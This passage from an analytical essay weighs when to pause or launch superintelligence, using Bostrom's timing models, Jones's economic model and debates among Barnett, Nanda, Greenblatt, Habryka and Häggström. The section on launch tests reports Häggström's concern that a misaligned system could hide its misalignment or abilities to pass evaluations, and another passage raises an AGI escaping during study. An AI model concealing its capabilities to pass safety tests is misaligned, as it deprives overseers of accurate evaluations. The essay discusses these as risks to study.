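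The argument also assumes that the catastrophe is certain. If the risk is 10%, people have a 90% chance of living out their ordinary lives even without the pause, and a five-year pause raises their expected remaining life by only about 1%. If the risk is 50%, the increase is about 8%. The commenter's figure is roughly right for someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone in ten years, but far too high for most other people. Even a 1% increase comes to 3.7 billion life-years across the world.

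Matthew Barnett, who said in the same discussion that he leans towards faster AI development, accepted the reasoning for a danger with no upside. He agreed that it would be good to postpone an asteroid strike that was going to destroy complex life, even with no hope of preventing it. But he disagreed that AI is comparable, because he expects that advanced AI could cure people. If so, some of the people who die during a pause would have lived much longer without the pause.

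## Charging a delay with the deaths AI might have prevented

The third account counts those people as a loss from the delay. It starts from the extra years that people now alive would gain if advanced AI went well and transformed medicine. Each year, 63.6 million people die. If a safe superintelligence would have given each of them the 1,400 years that Bostrom assumes, a one-year delay would lose 89 billion life-years. Postponing an inevitable catastrophe by ten years would add only 80 billion.

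For anyone who counts only people alive today, this is the best argument against delay, because the people who would die during the delay count as much as the people it would protect. The argument assumes that advanced AI would defeat ageing, or at least greatly reduce it, and that nothing else would do so equally soon. The first two accounts required neither assumption.

### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

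Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which several writers have used, because a roulette player who does nothing is safe. His patient has severe heart disease and can expect to live for several more months without an operation, with a small but growing risk of dying each day. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it works, it gives many more years in better health. Whether to operate depends on how dangerous the operation is and how much life it would add. If a more skilful surgeon will soon be available, it may be better to wait, depending on how likely the patient is to die before then.

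The comparison fits some people much better than others. An 80-year-old with heart failure is in roughly the position of Bostrom's patient, who has a few months to live, but the average person has about 45 years left. The patient also decides only for himself, whereas whoever launches superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including children who could otherwise expect to live another seven decades.

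Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, people live another 40 years on average. With it, they face a probability *x* of dying at once, and otherwise live another 1,400 years on average. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. If success added only 20 years, so that people lived another 60 years on average, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%.

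The rule can also allow for a better life after success. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the hazards without superintelligence and after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case. Launching then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

| Average years left after success | Limit if life is as good as now | Limit if life is twice as good | Limit if life is ten times as good |
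|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

Critics have objected to the 97% figure. The rule compares averages, so it treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that 97% of people die and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Few people would call the second outcome a success. Bostrom has replied that he meant the rule to show only that average life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. The rule doesn't account for how the years are distributed or whether the thousandth year is worth as much as the first.

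The limit also depends on age, particularly when the benefit is modest. Suppose success would add 20 years to everyone's life. On the 2026 life table, an 80-year-old has 8.5 years left, so launching raises their life expectancy if the risk is below 70%. A five-year-old has 71 years left, so their limit is 22%. If success would add 1,400 years instead, the limits would be 99% for the 80-year-old and 95% for the five-year-old.

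### The best date to launch

People could also launch the system later, after researchers have made it safer. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, everyone faces a yearly hazard of death *m*₀ of 1/40, or 2.5%, until launch. If the launch succeeds, the hazard drops to *m*₁, or 1/1,400. If it fails, everyone dies.

The risk of failure is *p*₀ today, and it shrinks by a fixed percentage of itself each year. After *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). If researchers remove 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. Someone alive today can then expect to live

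*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

years if the launch happens at time *t*. The first term is the life that people live while they wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow.

The best date is the one that makes *E*(*t*) as large as possible. Its rate of change is

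*E*′(*t*) = e^(−*m*₀*t*) × [1 − *m*₀/*m*₁ + *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)e^(−*rt*) / *m*₁]

While the bracket is positive, waiting a little longer adds to life expectancy. Setting it to zero and rearranging gives

*p*₀e^(−*rt*) = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

The left side is the risk at the moment of launch. The right side contains only the two hazards and the speed of safety progress, so the risk at which people should launch doesn't depend on how high it was at first. The starting risk determines only how long it takes to get there:

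*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the risk is already low enough that the best choice is to launch at once.

If progress cuts the risk by a tenth of its current level each year, people should launch when the risk falls to 18.6%. That takes about eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%.

The two waits differ greatly in value. With a starting risk of 50%, an immediate launch gives people an expected 700 years of life. Waiting 9.4 years raises this to about 910, because the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch rises from 50% to 64%. With a starting risk of 20%, an immediate launch gives 1,120 years and the eight-month wait adds less than one more, so the precise date shouldn't be taken very seriously.

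The table combines waiting times from Bostrom with the launch risk that his formula implies for each speed of progress:

| Share of risk removed each year | Launch when risk falls to | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
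| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

Very slow and very fast progress in reducing the risk both lead to early launches. When progress is very slow, a year of waiting removes almost no risk while 2.5% of people die, so people may as well launch while more of them are alive to benefit. When progress is very fast, it is worth waiting for a much lower risk, but the risk falls to that level quickly. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when researchers remove around 8% of the remaining risk each year. If they remove less than about 2.3% a year, it is best to launch immediately.

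The waits become longer when the starting risk is extreme. At 1% progress a year, a starting risk of 99% justifies waiting 35.5 years. (For a starting risk of 95%, Bostrom lists 14.3 years, the same as for 80%. This seems to be a slip, since his formula gives 31.4.)

All these waits were calculated using a risk of death more than three times the world's present death rate. With a lower risk, fewer people would die during a wait. Bostrom also builds more elaborate models, with discounting, risk aversion and a pause after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely. He doesn't present any of them as a policy. He notes that, among other problems, a badly designed pause could shift development to less careful developers or turn into a permanent ban.

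### Launching at once or never

Without safety progress, *r* is zero and the bracket in *E*′(*t*) is constant over time. It is negative if the risk is below 97.1% and positive if it is above. The best choice is therefore to launch at once or never, rather than after a wait of five or 50 years.

This happens because nobody ages in the model. Someone who has survived ten years of waiting still has 40 years left on average, and the launch is exactly as dangerous as before, so the choice is the same as it was ten years ago. If launching was a good idea then, it still is, and nothing has changed except that some people have died; otherwise, people should keep waiting.

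Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, put the limit far lower for the same situation in a discussion with Matthew Barnett. He guessed that someone with a common-sense concern for existing people would delay indefinitely if the expected share of people killed by advanced AI were above a limit somewhere between 5% and 20%. He assumed that delay wouldn't lower the risk and that there was no global emergency. He was unsure of the range and said he wouldn't be surprised if most people's real limit was much lower, since people tend to dislike risk. This wasn't his own position, as he cares mostly about the long-term future and would be unhappy with an indefinite delay even if the risk were unavoidably high.

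Under Bostrom's rule, a person would accept a risk of up to 5% if success added about two years to the 40 they already have, and up to 20% if it added ten. Greenblatt's common-sense person, whose limit is in that range rather than at 97%, therefore either expects very little life extension or counts each of a possible thousand extra years as only a small fraction of a year. The second seems more likely, since few people would bet their own life and their children's on a coin toss for a thousand years, even if the bet raised their average lifespan.

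Greenblatt also thought that most people care more about children growing up than about old people escaping ageing. A rule that adds up years of life can't capture this preference, because it counts every year equally, no matter who lives it.

### A pause that costs 680 million lives

Barnett made the simplest estimate of what a pause would cost in 2025, in a debate with the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda. Three years earlier, Nanda, in *Post 45*, had argued that a chance of at least 1% that AI causes an existential catastrophe, together with a smaller chance from engineered diseases, was enough to justify the main practical priorities of effective altruism. Barnett replied with an example:

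1. AI has a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe.
2. A ten-year pause halves that risk to 1%.
3. About 68 million people a year die during the pause, and AI-driven medicine could have saved them.
4. The pause therefore costs 680 million lives, or about 8.3% of the world's population, and removes a 1% risk of death for everyone.

One percent of the population is 83 million people, so on these numbers the pause would cause about eight times as many deaths as it would prevent. Barnett added that a two-year pause would fail the same test even if it also halved the risk. That is correct, because about 136 million people would die during those two years. A pause that halved the risk would pass only if it lasted less than about 15 months.

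The argument depends mostly on step 3, which assumes that medicine would save everyone who dies in the decade, starting on the day of the launch. But researchers would have to develop and test cures, and companies would have to manufacture them. This lag helps the case for a pause less than one might expect. If cures always arrived ten years after the launch, a ten-year pause would move them from ten years away to 20. The pause would then be charged with the deaths in the second decade instead of the first, and at 2026 death rates, about 800 million people now alive will die in the second.

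A better objection is that slowing dangerous AI need not slow medicine equally. Nanda expected there were ways to get many of the benefits of a pause while allowing much more biomedical research to continue. If narrower AI systems or ordinary science would save half of the 680 million anyway, the deaths charged to the delay would fall to 340 million, which is still four times the benefit in Barnett's example.

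People also disagree about whether a pause would kill anyone. Barnett wrote that it would. In a later discussion of Bostrom's paper, one supporter of faster development compared a government that enforces a pause to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation. An opponent replied that a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure has not harmed the patients who then die, because the disease killed them. The distinction between causing a death and failing to prevent it doesn't change how long anyone lives, but it matters a great deal for deciding who is to blame, and many people think that governments need a stronger reason to cause a death.

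Nanda agreed that, under Barnett's assumptions, pausing does more harm than good if it lowers the risk by less than about one percentage point per year and future lives count for nothing. But he had given his 1% as a lower bound that was easy to defend, not as his estimate of the danger. He expected a year of pause to lower the risk by "notably higher" than one point, though he admitted this was more controversial. He also thought a true pause was nearly impossible.

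Their disagreement was therefore mostly about how much safer a year of delay would make the launch. Elsewhere, Barnett doubted that even a long and well-timed delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount. He acknowledged that he hadn't said much to justify this.

### How fast the risk has to fall

Nanda's one point a year is an estimate of the break-even rate, the fall in catastrophe risk per year of delay at which waiting gains as much as it costs. Bostrom's model gives a formula for it. If *d* is the share of people who die in a year and *p* is the current risk, waiting pays if the risk falls by more than

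*d* × (1 − *p*) − *m*₁

per year. The first part is the cost of waiting. A share *d* of people die, and each of them had a chance of 1 − *p* of a very long life. The second part is a small allowance for the extra year that everyone else lives before facing the risk.

The break-even rate depends heavily on *d*. With the world's actual death rate of 0.77% and a 2% risk, it is 0.68 points a year, so Nanda's figure of about one point is somewhat high but close enough for a debate. With Bostrom's hazard of 2.5%, it is 2.4 points a year, which no pause could achieve for even one year because the total risk is only two points.

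A higher risk makes waiting easier to justify. At a 20% risk, the break-even rate falls to 0.54 points a year with actual death rates, and at 50% it falls to 0.31. Someone who dies during the wait loses only a chance at a long life, and that chance is smaller when the launch is more dangerous. A dangerous launch also leaves more risk to remove. At a 50% risk, researchers would need to remove less than a hundredth of the danger each year to break even.

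Under the formula, whether a delay benefits someone depends heavily on their age. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20%. Someone in their twenties, whose chance of dying is about 0.14% a year, benefits from waiting if it lowers the catastrophe risk by just 0.04 percentage points a year. For someone in their eighties, whose chance of dying is close to 10% a year, waiting would have to lower the catastrophe risk by about eight points a year, enough to eliminate it in two and a half years.

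Nanda, who was in his mid-twenties, said that slowing AI was very good for him from a purely selfish point of view, because he was unlikely to die of natural causes in the next 20 years. Barnett replied that a typical 25-year-old American man has a 4.3% chance of dying before 45, about the same as Barnett's own estimate of the chance that AI would kill him within 20 years. He also asked whether Nanda had any old relatives he cared about. Nanda later used an AI research tool to estimate his own chance of dying in that period at 1.5% to 3%, and agreed that waiting 20 years for AGI had a small but real downside for him.

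Barnett and Greenblatt disagreed about how much a year of delay would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe for most people to accept it. Greenblatt thought the answer was closer to 0.1 percentage points than to one. He started from the death rate of Americans in their thirties, about 0.25% a year, and roughly halved it because people care especially about children. Barnett thought the answer was closer to one point, since societies spend enormous sums on health care and medical research and very little on preventing extinction. He also pointed out that much ordinary medicine already slows the damage of ageing, even though it isn't described that way.

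Much of this dispute is about whose death rate to use. The average death rate is right for adding up everyone's life-years equally, but it far exceeds most people's own risk of dying, because people over 65 account for most deaths but only 11% of the population. If everyone voted solely for their own survival, a majority could therefore favour a delay that lowered total life-years.

### The same pause counted in life-years

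Barnett's comparison counts deaths, so it treats dying of old age during the pause as the same loss as being killed by AI. He recognised that this is reasonable only if AI would greatly extend life. Counting life-years instead shows how much the comparison depends on that condition.

The table below covers people alive in 2026 and uses that year's life table. During a ten-year pause, 0.68 billion of them would die, and the group would live 80 billion life-years in total. Without life extension, the remaining 7.62 billion would have 292 billion life-years left. The table compares an immediate launch with a launch after the pause, under three assumptions about what a successful launch would give everyone still alive: no extra life, 20 extra years each, or 1,400 years each.

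| Risk now and after the pause | Benefit of success | Life-years, launch now | Life-years, launch after pause | Effect of the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, then 1% | No extra life | 365 billion | 369 billion | +4.5 billion |
| 2%, then 1% | 20 extra years | 527 billion | 520 billion | −7 billion |
| 2%, then 1% | 1,400 years | 11,388 billion | 10,641 billion | −746 billion |
| 20%, then 10% | No extra life | 298 billion | 343 billion | +45 billion |
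| 20%, then 10% | 20 extra years | 430 billion | 480 billion | +50 billion |
| 20%, then 10% | 1,400 years | 9,296 billion | 9,681 billion | +385 billion |

Without life extension, Barnett's pause is worth having. The 680 million people would have died at the same time without the pause, so they lose nothing by it, and people alive today live an average of six and a half months longer.

The pause stops being worthwhile once a successful launch adds about eight years to the life of everyone still alive. To reject the pause, someone who agrees with Barnett about the risk needs to believe that superintelligence would lengthen lives about as much as several decades of ordinary progress would, but not that it would defeat ageing and let people live 1,400 years.

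If each person has 1,400 years of life at stake, Barnett's pause loses an average of 90 years per person. Even a pause that eliminated the 2% risk would lose 77. A ten-year pause can't save more years than it loses if the starting risk is below 7.5%, because too many people die during it. The threshold would be lower for a shorter pause.

If the risk starts at 20% and the pause halves it, the pause is worthwhile on all three assumptions. With 1,400 years at stake, the pause breaks even if it lowers the risk from 20% to 13.6%, an average of 0.64 percentage points a year. People who think the risk is high and a decade of research could halve it can therefore support a long pause while accepting all of Bostrom and Barnett's assumptions about medicine.

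### Why longer lives justify greater risks

Economists can reach a similar result without assuming lives of 1,400 years. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), published in *American Economic Review: Insights* as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for the benefits of AI. It considers whether to use AI at all, whereas Jones's later work on safety spending treats AI mainly as a danger to reduce.

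In Jones's first model, AI makes people richer but doesn't make them live longer. Each year of using it raises consumption by *g*, say 10%, and carries a probability *δ* of killing everyone, say 1%. The best policy is to keep using it until

*v* = *g* / *δ*

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is about six. With the values above, *g*/*δ* is ten. AI is worth using at first, but life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and they should stop when *v* reaches ten.

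How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called *γ*. If *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and consumption must rise 55-fold to bring *v* to ten. People should then use AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, well-being has an upper limit, and consumption needs to rise by only 57%. People should then stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%. If *δ* is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* is only five, and people should not use AI at all for any of the values of *γ* that Jones tried.

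His second model is closer to Bostrom's. AI carries a one-off risk of killing everyone when people adopt it. If they survive, the economy grows faster and they may also live longer. Jones calculates the total well-being *U* that people can expect in each case. They should adopt AI if the risk is below

*δ*\* = 1 − *U*(without AI) / *U*(with AI)

This has the same form as Bostrom's go/no-go rule, with well-being in place of years of life. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and the death rate either stays at 1% or falls to 0.5%, which gives a life expectancy of 200 years. The highest acceptable risks are:

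| *γ* | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, halving the death rate does far more to justify the risk than infinite wealth does. At a *γ* of 2, even infinite consumption would make each year at most about a sixth better than the average American's is now, and ordinary growth would deliver some of that improvement anyway. Longer life isn't subject to this limit, because it adds years instead of making each year richer. Jones describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as existential risk. In his model, people care about their total chance of dying, regardless of whether the cause is cancer or an AI catastrophe.

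Many of the results are between 25% and 30%, mainly because of the lower death rate. In the model, future well-being loses value at 2% a year, 1% from discounting and 1% from the chance of dying. Halving the death rate lowers the total to 1.5%, which makes a constant stream of well-being worth a third more (2/1.5 ≈ 1.33). People should then accept a risk of up to 25% (1 − 1.5/2) to get it. Faster growth adds the last few percentage points.

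Jones counts people born in the future as well as those now alive. Births affect his formula only by offsetting the discount rate, so the table's limits also apply to people now alive if they discount later years at 1% a year. If they don't discount later years at all, halving the death rate would by itself justify a risk of up to 50%. Bostrom's rule gives the same limit if success doubles the average time people have left.

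When *γ* is 2 or 3, Jones's limits are far below 97%, mainly because he assumes a much smaller gain in lifespan and gives less weight to distant years. If AI doesn't change the death rate, the limits run from 1.9% to 7.1%, around or below the bottom of Greenblatt's range. If AI halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy, they are all above 26%, which is higher than the top of that range and so more risk than Greenblatt's common-sense person would accept.

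Jones gives one reason his limits may be too high. His model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people, because each person faces the same risk in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk. Critics disliked the same feature in Bostrom's 97%. It results from counting only what each person stands to gain or lose.

He also leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer, though he notes that people might do better to delay until the risk stops falling and only then compare it with his limits. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extends the model by letting a pause or extra investment lower the risk. In August 2025, a correction to the code behind its results on pausing showed that some pause was best in cases where the original calculation had given the wrong answer.

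## Crediting a delay with the risk it removes

In the fourth account, a delay is valuable because of the safety work people do during it. The ten-year pause that halves a 20% risk shows how much a pause's effect depends on that work. The table separates what people gain or lose by waiting ten years with the risk still at 20% from what the fall to 10% adds.

| Change in life-years for people now alive | No extra life after success | 1,400 years after success |
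|---|---|---|
| Waiting ten years, risk still 20% | +16 billion | −682 billion |
| Lowering the risk from 20% to 10% | +29 billion | +1,067 billion |
| Total | +45 billion | +385 billion |

If AI wouldn't lengthen lives, about two-thirds of the gain from the pause comes from the reduction in risk. If AI would give everyone 1,400 years of life, waiting by itself does great harm, and the pause is worthwhile only because the safety work more than makes up for that harm.

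### How long supporters would wait

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want the longest delay. Bostrom describes their proposed global ban as a treaty of unlimited duration, which would also cover computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. They still seem to want superintelligence eventually, and suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses could help the world build it safely. Under that plan, safety research might progress slowly for decades and then much faster.

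Someone who counts only people alive today could also support a very long ban if they were as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares. If the starting risk is 99% and safety work removes 0.1% of the remaining risk each year, the best wait in Bostrom's simplest timing model is 58 years. If people also discount later years at 3%, it rises to 825 years, when only about nine people out of today's 8.3 billion would still be alive in the model. So when only people now alive count, Yudkowsky and Soares differ from Bostrom mainly over how likely a launch is to kill everyone.

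Ryan Greenblatt thinks a well-timed slowdown of five years or less could easily halve the risk, because it would massively increase the total amount of safety work. He also thinks a delay of about ten years before anyone builds wildly superhuman AI would probably make sense even for someone who counts only people alive today. During the delay, people would use closely controlled AI systems at or somewhat below the level of top human experts. These systems could help with safety research and perhaps reduce deaths from disease.

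The arithmetic supports Greenblatt if he is right about the halving. On the 2026 life table, with 1,400 years at stake per person, a five-year pause that cuts the risk from 20% to 10% gains about 800 billion life-years, twice as much as a ten-year pause that achieves the same cut. A five-year pause that halves the risk is worthwhile if the risk starts above about 7%, and a ten-year pause if it starts above about 14%. But these results depend on the halving, which is a guess. Greenblatt said only that a factor of two felt about right to him.

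In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), a reply to Bostrom, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström says he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He doesn't set a date.

### Taking a 1% risk every year

Some people who give priority to people alive today say that AI development should slow down only if each year of delay lowers the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected that anyone who applied this rule consistently would probably cause human extinction within a century, because they would accept at least a 1% chance of extinction every year in exchange for faster progress.

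His arithmetic is right. At a 1% risk every year, humanity's chance of surviving falls below one half after 69 years and is 37% after a century. At 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a century would be 90%.

Greenblatt replied that someone who wanted as many living people as possible to reach the age of 1,000 would keep taking such gambles only if there were no much safer way to get there. He also didn't expect many more choices of this kind after advanced AI. He thought people would face the trade-off between longer lives and human control over the future only once.

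The rule is about how fast a one-off risk falls, so following it doesn't necessarily mean running a 1% risk every year. Suppose a launch today would carry a 50% risk, and researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by more than one percentage point until the risk reaches 10%, which takes about 15 years. People who followed the rule would then launch once, at a 10% risk, which is still large but far below the 63% chance of extinction that Habryka's argument implies over a century.

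The gambles could repeat if each new generation of AI brings a new danger, but then the reason for taking them mostly disappears. Adding a 1% yearly chance of extinction would cut the 1,400-year life expectancy that Bostrom uses to about 93 years, so even a person who cared only about their own lifespan would have a strong reason to stop. Greenblatt is right that valuing present people doesn't commit anyone to endless gambling, provided they take the later gambles into account when deciding on the first.

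A worse flaw of the fixed 1% threshold is that it can require launching immediately even at a 90% risk. This happens if researchers remove only 1% of the remaining risk each year, because the risk then never falls by more than one point in a year. At a 90% risk, with actual death rates and 1,400 years at stake, the break-even rate is less than a hundredth of a point a year, so almost any safety progress would justify waiting.

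Habryka himself thinks future generations matter a great deal. He admitted the case for slowing down would be much weaker if they didn't, though he guessed it would still be foolish to rush towards AGI at the present pace. Greenblatt thought even the 1% rule would justify far more caution than the world was likely to show. He put the chance of a response anywhere near that cautious at about 7%.

Habryka later made a related objection to Bostrom's paper. By the same reasoning, he said, any earlier generation should have staked everything on a very slim chance of immortality. This is a fair criticism of Bostrom's simplest rule, with its 97% limit, but it is weaker against his more cautious models. In one, people discount later years at 3%, expect life after success to be twice as good, and get less value from each additional year. With no safety progress, the highest risk worth taking then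 falls to about 61%, so such a generation would still stake everyone's life on a 40% chance of success.

### Pausing once the system exists

The simple timing model assumes that safety work removes the same share of the risk every year. Bostrom thinks the pace will change when AGI arrives. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems and work on methods they hope will carry over. Afterwards, they can examine the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. Progress then slows once they have made the easiest improvements.

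Bostrom's multiphase model divides the time after AGI becomes available into four stages, each with its own rate of safety progress. The table applies one of his sets of assumptions to a system that would carry a 50% risk if launched the day it became available.

| Stage | Length | Share of risk removed per year | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial burst | 3.6 months | 70% | 34.8% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26.1% |
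| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 20.2% |
| Long tail | No end | 2% | 16.5% after ten years |

The first 1.3 years remove almost 24 percentage points of risk, and the next 15 years remove fewer than ten. This is the argument for a short pause late in development instead of a long one early on. Before AGI, at 5% progress a year, a 1.3-year pause would remove 6.5% of the risk, compared with 48% after AGI. An early pause would have to last almost 13 years to remove 48%. At Bostrom's hazard of 2.5% a year, 27% of people would die during those 13 years, compared with 3% during the short late pause.

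The next table gives the best pause lengths he finds after AGI becomes available, using the more cautious assumptions about discounting, quality of life and extra years. Before AGI, safety work removes 5% of the risk each year, so the risk is below its starting level by the time AGI arrives, unless it arrives immediately.

| AGI available in | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Starting risk 99% |
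|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | None | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

Many of the answers are exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because that is when a stage ends and progress slows. Bostrom chose these dates and rates to illustrate the idea and gives no data for them. The general conclusion that people should pause while progress is fast and launch once it slows is much more reliable than any particular number of months.

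The length of the fast stage matters most. If progress continued at 25% a year instead of dropping to 5% after a year, the best pause for a system with a 50% risk would grow from 1.3 years to about five. Greenblatt's plan to spend years working with controlled, expert-level AI makes sense if the fast stage lasts that long.

A longer pause would also be worthwhile if fewer people died during it, as Greenblatt hopes. Bostrom tries an extreme case in which the yearly risk of death drops to 1/1,400 as soon as AGI exists, even before anyone deploys it. If AGI arrives in five years and the starting risk of catastrophe is 50%, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3. He doubts that medicine would improve so quickly, since new treatments need long trials and then time to reach people around the world.

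Bostrom's model also allows people to speed up the work before AGI, and he advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building AGI quickly and then pausing before launch. Supporters of delay as prevention can accept only the pause. Suppose AGI would normally take five years and the starting risk is 50%. If people could build it immediately, the best plan in the model would be to do so, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a 26% risk. Taking the normal five years before the same pause would lower the risk to 20%. Hurrying therefore adds six percentage points to the risk of killing everyone, but it is still the best plan in the model because fewer people die of other causes before launch.

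The model also assumes that all the danger comes at launch. Someone who thinks an AGI-level system could escape or be stolen while researchers study it has a good reason to stop earlier, and none of these pause lengths account for that risk. A late pause also requires somebody able to stop at the right time. Bostrom thinks the leading developer is only a few months ahead, which might be enough for the initial burst but not for the year of fast progress after it.

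### Letting tests decide when to launch

Bostrom's last model drops the assumption that people know how dangerous the system is. When AGI becomes available, its risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Each time safety work removes another 20% of the remaining risk, researchers run a test. A system whose risk at that moment is *r* fails the test with probability *r* and otherwise passes.

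Before the first test, safety work has lowered the average risk from 50% to 40%. If the system passes, people should lower their estimate to 24%, because safer systems pass more often. If it fails, they should raise it to 64%. Two passes in a row bring the estimate down to 13%, while two failures leave it at 56%, even though researchers have improved the system in the meantime.

The best plan is then a rule for responding to the test results instead of a fixed date. If AGI is available now, and progress in the slower five-year stage is 5% a year, people who follow the best rule wait an average of 1.4 years if the system's true initial risk was 1% and 8.9 years if it was 99%. Without tests, they would have to choose the same length of pause for every case. The table compares the two approaches, averaged over all seven possible risks.

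| AGI available in | Progress before AGI and in the slower stage | Best fixed pause | Average pause with tests | Risk at launch, fixed pause | Risk at launch, with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 5% a year | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| 0 years | 10% a year | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| 5 years | 10% a year | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1% | 11.5% |
| 20 years | 10% a year | 3.6 months | 3.0 months | 4.2% | 4.2% |

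Testing can make the launch riskier. In the second row, it shortens the average pause by two years and raises the risk by 1.5 percentage points. People are still better off by Bostrom's measure, because they launch sooner when the tests go well. Someone who cared only about preventing a catastrophe would keep waiting even after the AI passes the tests.

The tests are also too weak to do more than separate a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible. They usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, and they are reliable only if dangerous systems fail as often as they should. Häggström, criticizing the head of the AI company Anthropic, warns that a misaligned superintelligence could well hide its misalignment or its abilities. He says evidence increasingly suggests that today's systems are starting to develop the situational awareness this would require. If dangerous systems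 learned to pass the tests, a run of good results would shorten the pause when people most needed it.

### Whether people would agree to the launch

Häggström objects mainly to what Bostrom's calculations leave out. Bostrom counts only people alive today, and mostly considers how long and how well they live, not what they want. Many of them also want humanity to continue after they die. Bostrom suggests that concern for others roughly cancels out, since grandparents would wait for the sake of their grandchildren and grandchildren would hurry for the sake of their grandparents. Häggström points out that this covers only people who already exist.

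Even modest concern for later generations changes the timing a lot. A reader of Bostrom's paper recalculated his simplest timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy to make the launch safer for those who come later. If the risk starts at 20% and safety progress cuts it by a tenth each year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. That lowers the risk at launch from 18.6% to about 6%, and life expectancy from 1,120 years to about 1,008. The wait became at least four years in every case Bostrom had listed, though the sacrifice achieves nothing where there is no safety progress.

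Häggström guesses that most ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this. Some of Bostrom's results do favour an immediate launch at a 95% risk, as Häggström also notes, but only when safety work makes no progress and people don't discount later years. With progress of just 0.1% a year, the same model gives a wait of 17 years.

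Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which goes a bit too far even for him, so he asks for a solid majority. When another critic made a similar point, Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision about an operation and still want an analysis of the risks. He added that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics. Häggström had expected this kind of answer and regards it as an excuse. He holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis first and leaving future generations for later, and he dreads policymakers taking it literally.

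Bostrom says clearly that his models don't imply any particular policy, but a slogan about when to hurry and when to slow down is easy to use as one. Requiring majority consent would probably lead to a later launch than his models suggest, even if everyone voted selfishly, because most people's own risk of dying is well below the average. The 2026 life table implies a hazard of about 0.4% a year between the ages of 30 and 60. If that hazard replaces 2.5% in his formula, and safety progress is 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk of catastrophe has fallen to about 3%. Starting from 20%, that would take nearly 18 years, compared with eight months at the 2.5% hazard.

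## How much depends on whether the cut in risk lasts

The four accounts agree about a measure that removes the danger immediately and permanently, but they disagree about measures that wear off. An agreement may lapse, a regulator may lose its powers, and every pause ends. The loss to people alive today when that happens depends on the kind of risk the measure was reducing.

### Risks people run once and risks they run every year

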